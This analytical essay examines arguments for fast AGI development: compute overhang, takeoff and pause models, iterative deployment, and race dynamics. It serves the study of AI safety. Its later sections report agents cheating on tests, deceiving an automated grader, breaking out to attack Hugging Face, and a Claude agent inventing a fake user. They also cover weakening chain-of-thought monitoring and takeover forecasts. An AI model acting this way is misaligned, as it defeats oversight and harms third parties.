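Yet Altman's defenders were right that the chips would not sit idle. By the second quarter of 2026, demand was growing faster than supply, mainly because AI agents can work for hours on one request. AI companies were tightening usage limits, and the rental price of four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, began to rise sharply. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could not use its giant Colossus 1 data centre, it arranged to hand the site over to Anthropic.

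The transfer is reassuring because it means that spare chips don't stay idle for long. It is also worrying, because a company with a better model can quickly get chips that someone else bought, which is how an overhang is supposed to contribute to a takeoff.

Newman expects the shortage to continue. He reports a forecast that AI will take most of the world's output of DRAM, a common type of memory chip, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. On the conventional view, by 2030 AI will be using most of the capacity for making advanced chips, and compute will no longer be able to grow at its present rate. A delay after that would add less to the overhang than the same delay now.

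The evidence so far counts against the version of the argument that Alexander reconstructed, in which people find all the easy improvements before AGI arrives. Second Thoughts reports that American companies are cutting the cost of a given level of AI capability tenfold every year. If researchers were running out of good ideas after several years of the most intensive AI research in history, the savings would probably be shrinking.

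The premises about coordination have a mixed record. The number of leading developers did stay small. Newman counts five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model costs, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, lead. He estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind.

But the companies did not show restraint, even though they had few competitors. In 2023, a commenter on the forum copy of OpenAI's statement, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, said that shorter timelines help coordination only if companies are really trying to coordinate, and that ChatGPT seemed to have made the race much worse. Newman says everyone in the industry feels they are in a race. By the time Altman and his rivals called for slower development in 2026, their models were far more powerful.

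### AI that does AI research

Newman thinks AI began to speed up its own development in 2026. Extra compute then means more researchers, as in Shulman's calculation, and more experiments running at once, as Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

This strengthens OpenAI's claim that compute affects the speed of takeoff. It also makes the build-out more troubling, because the data centres that serve customers today could later run millions of artificial researchers.

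The shortage of chips has not kept progress slow so far, though in the spring Newman thought that it might. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a graph of how well models predict text after pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it shows "remarkable acceleration over the past year or so". Predicting text is only one measure of ability, and companies may have gained more from better methods than from more chips. Still, the graph is some evidence against the hope that using all the world's compute would by itself make the final stage gradual.

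Nobody has tested whether building AGI early leads to a slower takeoff than building it late, and it may be impossible to test because there will be only one takeoff to observe. The best substitute is a model that makes its assumptions explicit.

### Gan's model

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Gan takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, compute doubles every six months regardless of how companies use it, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Better models also speed up research, making it ten times as fast by the end as at the start for the same compute.

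These rules are enough to calculate how the date of AGI would affect the length of takeoff. The table uses a start three years from now, with an 18-month takeoff, as the standard case and applies Gan's equations to the other cases.

| When takeoff starts | Growth of compute per year | Compute at the start (today = 1) | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| In three years | Fourfold | 64 | 18 months |
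| In two years | Fourfold | 16 | 27 months |
| In two years | Fivefold | 25 | 22 months |
| In three years | Fivefold | 125 | 14 months |
| In four years, after a one-year pause | Fourfold | 256 | 11 months |

The second row is the case OpenAI had in mind. AGI comes a year sooner, and takeoff lasts nine months longer because it begins with less compute, so on these assumptions the answer to OpenAI's question is yes. The next two cases put numbers on Lovely's objection. In the third row, the effort to get there sooner also raises the growth of compute to fivefold. More than half of the gain disappears, and the world gives up twelve months before takeoff to get four more during it. If the extra chips arrive without bringing AGI forward at all, takeoff is four months shorter, with no benefit in return.

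The last row supports warnings about pauses. A lab that stops for a year and then restarts gets through takeoff in 11 months. Gan gives a more extreme case in the paper, where a leading country that pauses for three years finishes takeoff 3.6 months after it restarts.

### Is a faster takeoff more dangerous?

Such a pause might seem like a mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that stopping AI development and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder, and prefers to adjust its speed instead.

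However, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about an early pause. It considers a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff and learns nothing about safety in that time. While it waits, the lab runs a small extra risk that its current model will cause a catastrophe. It then has more compute, so it passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster and spends fewer months with very dangerous models in use. This lowers the risk by more than the wait raised it, so the overall probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points.

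That result assumes that the lab's speed doesn't affect the total danger of moving to stronger systems, and anyone who worries about overhangs would reject that assumption. In the model, each step up to a stronger system is dangerous because nobody yet knows the new system's properties. If the lab takes these steps twice as fast, the danger per month doubles but the number of months halves. The case for a slow takeoff is that developers who go through five generations of a model in a month can't study any of them properly, so each step is more likely to go wrong. If that effect is strong enough, the benefit of the pause disappears.

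The benefits are much larger when safety research continues during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a leading country and its rival have a combined 80% chance of causing a catastrophe if they race. If both pause for 12 months and keep working on safety, this falls to 27%. A 24-month pause reduces it to 7%, even though the takeoff that follows is much faster.

Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the normal level of effort removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later stage, and that research done before takeoff is as useful as research done during it, which defenders of speed deny. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish makes the world safe from the other country's AI. If it does not, the 24-month pause leaves the danger at 79%, because the rival still goes through its own takeoff.

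### Why growing compute makes a pause harder to keep

Gan's paper is mainly about a different problem with unused compute, which would arise during a pause. Suppose two rival countries agree to stop improving their AI when one, the follower, is six months behind. The follower could cheat by continuing in secret, partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader already knows. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Most of its early progress would come from copying, which gets slower as the gap closes.

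The gap between their models stays the same while both keep the agreement. But data centres keep growing, so a secret project gets faster the later it begins. A year into the pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and two years in, only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond.

Inspections can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. At the beginning, a 32% chance of discovery within the 12 months is enough, because a country that gets caught loses the benefits of the agreement and is back in the race. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the same chance of discovery, which costs more. Eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months.

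This date depends on values that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. Gan also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes its paused models. If all that matters is who finishes takeoff first, the follower gains little by cheating, because in this scenario the leader still wins after its restart.

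The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. As long as compute keeps growing, a pause gets harder to enforce every month. But this is a reason for the agreement to cover chips, with something like the limit on compute growth that OpenAI suggested in 2023. Slower growth would also leave less of an overhang at the end.

### Other ways to get a longer takeoff

Companies or governments could try to lengthen takeoff directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. Delaying each model's use in building its successors would lengthen takeoff without bringing AGI any closer.

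In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move compute from research on new capabilities to serving customers and to safety. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of compute. They estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement, by about a year. The chips would stay in use, so there would be no overhang in the ordinary sense. But a company that went back from 19% to 64% would more than triple its research compute at once, so someone would have to prevent that.

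How much these differences matter depends on how long it takes to solve alignment. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). If so, the nine extra months that an early AGI might provide on the assumptions most favourable to OpenAI would not be nearly enough.

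## Does building and releasing early teach us how to make AI safe?

Altman's second argument for speed is that building and releasing AI early helps us learn to make it safe. This argument combines two claims: people adapt better to many small releases of AI than to one large one, and nobody can work out how to align powerful AI without fairly powerful AI to study. A company could accept either claim without the other. For example, it could study capable models in private for years, or release weak ones every month and learn little about alignment.

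### Releasing AI in small steps

OpenAI calls its practice of releasing successive models, and learning from each before the next, iterative deployment. In a February 2023 statement, the company argued that a gradual transition would give the public and officials time to understand AI, see its faults for themselves and write rules while the stakes were still low. Altman repeated the argument in *Reflections*. A later OpenAI post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, uses the phrase to describe how the company itself learns, by studying how its systems behave in real use and refining the safeguards as those systems improve.

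The claim about society is plausible. A teacher who noticed students using a weak chatbot to write essays in 2022 could change the homework before a better chatbot arrived. If OpenAI had kept its models private until 2026, the same teacher would have had to start with agents that can do a whole term's coursework.

But progress can be fast even when it is released in small steps. If a company makes two years' progress in one year and releases it in eight small instalments, legislators still have half as long to respond to the total. So iterative deployment is a reason to release what a company has already built, not to build it sooner. The case for building sooner has to rest on the claim about research.

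### Christiano's defence of training from human feedback

Paul Christiano made the most careful version of that case. He used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Some people worried about AI risk thought Christiano had done harm, because RLHF made AI more useful and therefore more profitable, which would bring dangerous systems sooner.

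Paul Christiano replied to critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers usually make progress by solving real problems one at a time. Critics could predict that a model would learn to please its raters without really helping them, but he thought they would learn more by building and studying such a model. He added that more ambitious alignment methods need many of the same parts, such as a way to train an AI on judgments that are expensive to collect.

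He expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those would show deception and similar problems in a form worth studying. He also thought that holding back useful methods would leave people underestimating AI for longer, so change would be more abrupt when they realized what it could do. He guessed that his own work had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days.

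Christiano concluded that these effects "claw back most of the benefits of slowing down". That is a weaker claim than OpenAI's, because it implies that slowing down still does a little good. He was defending a piece of safety research against the charge that it did more harm than good, while OpenAI was saying that AGI would be safer if it came soon.

Readers of the essay argued about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI development. One commenter estimated that it had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Someone defending Christiano's side replied that this was 2–5% of all AI investment, and guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The first commenter thought this money would go more directly towards AGI, and so speed it up three to five times as much. These figures are all guesses, but a release leaves everybody with less time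 before AGI, including people who learn nothing from it.

Another objection in the discussion was that lessons from weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Suppose a researcher finds that an AI tampers with the source of its own reward, and stops this by penalising the AI whenever it comes close to doing so. A more capable AI might still pick up harmless-looking knowledge for other reasons and later combine it into a new way of tampering that the penalty doesn't cover.

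### Would a pause in 2023 have been wasted?

Dario Amodei, writing with hindsight, made a stronger claim than Christiano. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slower development now but wrote that the idea "made little sense" in 2023. He asked what supporters of a pause would have done with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger.

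He is right that the models have changed. GPT-4 could not have organised hundreds of copies of itself to fool a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The six-month pause that the open letter called for might also have delayed a useful discovery. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results on reasoning models to mid-2023, within those six months. These models write out their thinking before they answer, and reading it became OpenAI's main way of checking them for bad intentions.

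Even so, "little sense" is too strong. Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF between 2017 and 2020 on models far weaker than GPT-4, and Amodei, then Christiano's manager, encouraged the work, so researchers could learn something useful from weak models. The open letter would also have left companies free to study GPT-4. The pause would have been useless only if they had run out of things to learn from that model almost as soon as it was released. Amodei doesn't show that they had, and he is judging his own decision, since he heads a company that kept building in 2023.

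### Early time and late time

Christiano and Amodei both think that time is more valuable when AI is more capable. In the calculations from Gan's model, in the case most favourable to OpenAI, hurrying removed twelve months before takeoff and added nine during it. To justify hurrying, a month during takeoff must therefore be worth at least one and a third earlier months. If hurrying also made compute grow faster, it added only four months during takeoff, so each had to be worth at least three earlier ones.

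The three-to-one ratio is easy to believe for experiments on how AI agents behave, because researchers could have studied the models of 2020 for a decade without seeing agents conspire. It is much less plausible for other kinds of work. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law gains little from nine extra months at the end, and training a profession of auditors or securing a data centre against foreign spies takes years however capable the models are.

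*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published a few weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, describes a strategy of getting "as close to dangerous AI as possible" and then stopping to do safety work. Grace included it in a long list of reasons people gave her for not slowing AI down, many of which she thought were at least somewhat wrong.

Several of the alternatives Grace suggested need an early start. One is to work on theory before building larger models. Another is for laboratories to agree in advance what precautions to take in particular situations, as genetic engineers did at the Asilomar conference in the 1970s. Governments could also regulate the production and sale of chips. Stopping just before the danger relies on this kind of preparation too, because somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as too close, and somebody has to be able to make a company stop.

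This reply has two problems. Early rules may be bad, since regulators know little about a technology that doesn't exist yet, an objection Grace also lists. Early research may also achieve little. Grace jokes that people worried about AI spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence before deciding it was too hard. Time early on is probably most useful for general preparation that would help whatever form AI took, such as better security and inspectors with legal powers.

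### What researchers learned from released models

Capable models led to discoveries about alignment. The most important concern the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues gave programming tasks to models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. They had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought and flag signs of cheating. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini effectively, and reading the reasoning could work far better than watching only what the model did.

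People will eventually have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, and they have a much better chance of doing so if they can read a model's chain of thought than if they see only its finished work. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations recommended more research on this method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warned that it lets some misbehaviour through.

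OpenAI then tried to measure how well the method would last. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. The company's researchers studied how this changes when a model thinks for longer, gets more reinforcement learning (training by reward), or has larger-scale initial training. They again reported that reading the reasoning of models such as GPT-5 Thinking can be far more effective than monitoring only their actions and outputs. The post on iterative deployment added that reasoning models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, which made it harder to teach them to hide things.

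These results support the claim about research, since nobody could have tested the method before reasoning models existed. They give less support to the claim about release, because OpenAI could have run both studies on models it never sold. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it showed users the answers but hid the chain of thought, which was the evidence most useful for alignment. Pachocki explains that the main purpose was to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good, which could have taught the model to conceal its intentions.

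### The strongest models stay inside

Release teaches the public even less when companies use their strongest models internally first. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August 2026. A model may therefore already be helping to build the next one before outsiders have seen it and can begin to adapt.

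In July 2026, copies of an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no human had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model on its own isolated virtual computer, and intended them to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and around 700 then took part in the attack.

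The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that the trouble began with tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not earned. Hundreds of agents therefore cooperated on ways to deceive the grader, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the grader worked.

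They were wrong about the grader, which made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things as they thought for longer.

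Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 records and found that agents had planted false entries in about 7% of them. These entries were small tests that a reader could easily spot. They were aimed at the grader, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

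The investigation had limits. It covered one week of activity, left out what the agents had done during training, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### Which side did the incident support?

The incident is good evidence that researchers can learn things from capable models that they can't learn from weak ones. Investigators could read the agents' reasoning for joining the attack, including that of one agent that carried on after describing the attack as "arguably unauthorized". The damage was small compared with what a stronger system might do, so this was the kind of early, survivable mistake that supporters of learning by experience hope for.

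The Hugging Face intrusion is poor evidence that releasing models teaches us how to make them safe. The activity came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's main line of models, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

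OpenAI was also slow to learn from evidence it already had. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff rebuilt the affected system, incidentally erasing the messages, and the tests resumed. Agents soon built another board. When the company later reread the models' reasoning from training, it found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common before the attack. More time and better procedures for passing on warnings might have helped OpenAI notice this sooner, but a stronger model would not have. In that respect, the incident supports the case for building institutions early.

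Commentators drew different lessons:

| Who | What they took from the incident |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "warning shot": safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities, with slower progress when necessary |
| Amodei | A reason for the whole industry to slow down |
| Pachocki | Evidence that present alignment training is brittle |
| METR | Outsiders should investigate the most serious incidents in depth |

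Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet, and urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. METR made its proposal soon after OpenAI admitted its involvement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log such events systematically and find out why the agents had acted as they did. People thought the agents had been trying to steal answers until the investigation showed that most were targeting the grader. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

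Nobody in this group took the incident as a reason to speed up. Pachocki's essay comes closest to making that argument. He thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI built by others, for example by finding weaknesses in important computer systems before attackers do. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

### Why reading a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable

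Pachocki's essay contains both the best recent support for learning by building and the best evidence that the lessons go out of date. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do its assigned task) from value alignment (whether it follows good principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new). Value alignment is harder because the model has to apply what it learned in training to situations its trainers never thought of.

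Developers have two main ways to train a model to behave well, and Pachocki describes a weakness in each. One is to reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, but the model may then behave well only in situations like those it trained on. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers. The other is to build on the good behaviour in the text that a model first learns from. But if developers then train the model hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to use well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

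No theory predicts how a model will generalise, and Pachocki doubts that anybody will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to check by experiment, and OpenAI has mainly bet on reading the chain of thought. The idea is to reward a model for its results and never for how its reasoning looks. Training then gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning, so monitors can see it there.

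Pachocki now reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers do have to supervise those messages, so the pressure to look good can spread to the reasoning. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. They can also solve harder problems without writing anything down, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

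OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra around the start of September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the company's safety documentation, says that monitoring works substantially less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra is much better at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI had called the lack of that control reassuring. Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. That may be true, but it is harder to check when the model is harder to monitor.

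Pachocki points out that advances in alignment have been closely tied to advances in capability. RLHF was key to the first AI assistants, and reasoning models made it possible to monitor reasoning. A company that stopped building models might therefore also have stopped finding such methods. But if each new generation of models weakens the method that worked on the last one, faster progress helps researchers learn more each year while giving them less time to use what they learn.

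Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that can directly examine the activity inside a model's network. He also wants increasingly automated research to focus on alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that an AI able to do alignment research looks very similar to one able to improve itself. The plan to learn safety from stronger AI may therefore require the same system that people need to make safe. In a separate post that Kahn quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned recursive self-improvement.

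### Christiano's warning in 2026

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026, as Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. His change of tone attracted attention because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe.

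He went further in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) records in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

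In an interview published days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the chance of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He thought it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them down. He saw about a one-in-three chance that somebody would build superintelligence within a year at the current pace. These are one expert's judgments, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. But Christiano helped invent the method that made chatbots useful, and had defended working on it when others thought it would bring the danger sooner.

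Christiano's view of that method has changed less than his forecast. In 2023 he called it a basic solution to build on. At the lectures, he and Hinton described it as a temporary band-aid, because it rewards an AI for getting high ratings, which is different from wanting to help (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code to a public website during a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the project's maintainers got in its way, the agent invented another user to vouch for it. Critics in 2023 could only predict behaviour like this, but researchers can now study it, as Christiano said they would be able to.

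Researchers may not be able to study AI behaviour in the laboratory for much longer. Christiano told his audience that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, building a more capable model may teach researchers less about how it will act outside tests.

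Christiano still expects to learn from capable AI. He told Patel that better grading and fixes for cheating should help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes that AI systems will solve the remaining problems during the intelligence explosion. That makes the late months as valuable as he thought in 2023, if companies can slow down enough to use them.

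Christiano doubts that companies can yet hold back a very powerful system for safety testing, because their security is too weak. Spies could steal the system or the methods behind it, and the company that built it would then be afraid to wait. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, as quoted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

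## If someone will build it anyway, is it safer for careful companies to lead?

Altman's third argument for speed predates OpenAI. On May 25, 2015, he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn as much as people at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public in their later court case and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

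Altman may have been right that nobody could stop AI forever, but that doesn't determine when it arrives, and he doesn't consider in the email whether anyone could slow it down. It also doesn't follow that a new laboratory makes AI development safer. A careful newcomer helps if it builds AI first or persuades the others to be careful, but it does harm if it loses and its rivals have hurried because of it.

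OpenAI was in a hurry from its first day. On December 11, 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Three weeks earlier, Brockman had hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning. By February 2016, Musk had told him that DeepMind was causing "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would hire the best people in the world or "get whipped". In June 2015, Altman had suggested that they hold back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way.

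In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

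This is a remarkable promise for a company to make, but it covers only a rival that OpenAI considers careful, and a race against a careless rival would be more dangerous. OpenAI also decides whether a rival qualifies, and people who started a laboratory because they distrusted the existing ones may be slow to decide that a competitor deserves their help. Until the promise takes effect, the charter requires OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside.

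### Anthropic and the race to the top

The next people to start a laboratory because they distrusted an existing one came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei left with his sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Amodei believed that a company could scale AI quickly and also build it safely, while Altman put speed and market dominance first. This summary of the quarrel flatters Amodei's side, but it also shows that Anthropic's founders did not leave because they wanted to go slowly.

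They explained their reasoning in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Like Christiano, the company argued that safety researchers need capable models to study, and added that some safety methods work only on large ones. It admitted that this created a "difficult trade-off". Safety research might bring dangerous technology sooner, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier.

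Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe. If existing methods were nearly enough, it would mostly help people get the benefits of AI sooner. If safety was difficult but achievable, it would find better methods and spread them. If safety was impossible, it would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm", which would require a company at the frontier to announce that its own product should not exist. Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it might be in that last situation, since the signs could be sudden and hard to spot.

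In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it does not discuss incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, so a promise to resist those incentives needed more explanation. Matuschak also asked why other laboratories would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

Amodei answers the second question with what he calls the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using competition to spread them. He insists that it does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more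 interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

He concedes "a real tension". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The first version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, shows how awkward this tension is. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, as a careful company should under Anthropic's own theory. Late that year, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, Altman immediately told staff to rush out a competing product, and ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. Anthropic then began to release Claude, explaining that the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic had given up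 a commercial lead of several months, but OpenAI still hurried because it had heard a rumour that Claude existed.

### What the other developers thought

Google DeepMind was the company the newcomers feared, so it had no need to argue that a newcomer should build human-level AI first. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has shared their short timelines, saying human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". Like OpenAI, his company has placed some of its hopes for safety in future AI that would help people oversee other AI, or even replace them in that role.

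According to a journalist's email in the archive, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, said in 2016 that fears about AI seemed far-fetched and called Musk's "hysterical". If he was right, it would hardly matter for safety which company led.

Musk replied that a powerful technology can always do both good and harm, and that no one company or person should control AI, which was "why we created OpenAI". According to Fortune (2023), he had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, but he left on bad terms and later complained about what it had become. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and had launched xAI by July. Hagy (2023) writes that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and so raced each other to build a superintelligence that shared human interests.

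Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google, Amodei founded Anthropic after falling out with OpenAI's leaders, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with them too. Each founder could sincerely believe that the world needed one more careful competitor. Any founder who trusts his own judgment more than his rivals' can use this argument, so it never gives anyone a reason to stop. Each new company also made the claim that someone would build AGI anyway a little more accurate.

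### The argument about China

In Washington, the feared rival is usually China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects examples. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. In 2024 a congressional commission on China asked for a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race to AGI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called winning "imperative". OpenAI also cited the race in arguing against restrictions on training on copyrighted material, an issue that has little to do with who controls superintelligence.

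Amodei still makes the argument. In November 2026 he wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The fear is reasonable if AGI brings what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world. Few people would want an authoritarian government to have that. But the argument holds only if China is racing or about to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2025 research which found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment supported that claim. They noted that governments were still putting little money into the most advanced systems and that many of those systems were free to download, which would be strange in a real race. If they were right, Americans who said a race was under way risked causing one.

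That evidence is more than a year old, and it concerned governments more than companies. But even if China is racing, American companies could slow down for a while without losing first place if Chinese models are about eight months behind, as Newman estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back, such as restricting its supply of chips.

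### Why racing may not pay even for the winner

*Against racing to AGI* is useful because it grants most of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI is coming soon and might let one country dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then ask whether racing serves a country's own interests. They treat the decision as a game between two players, each of whom can race or hold back. The table shows one player's payoffs, where a higher number is better.

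| | Both hold back | Only you race | Only your rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As supporters of racing see it** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **After counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **After doubting that the winner could dominate** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

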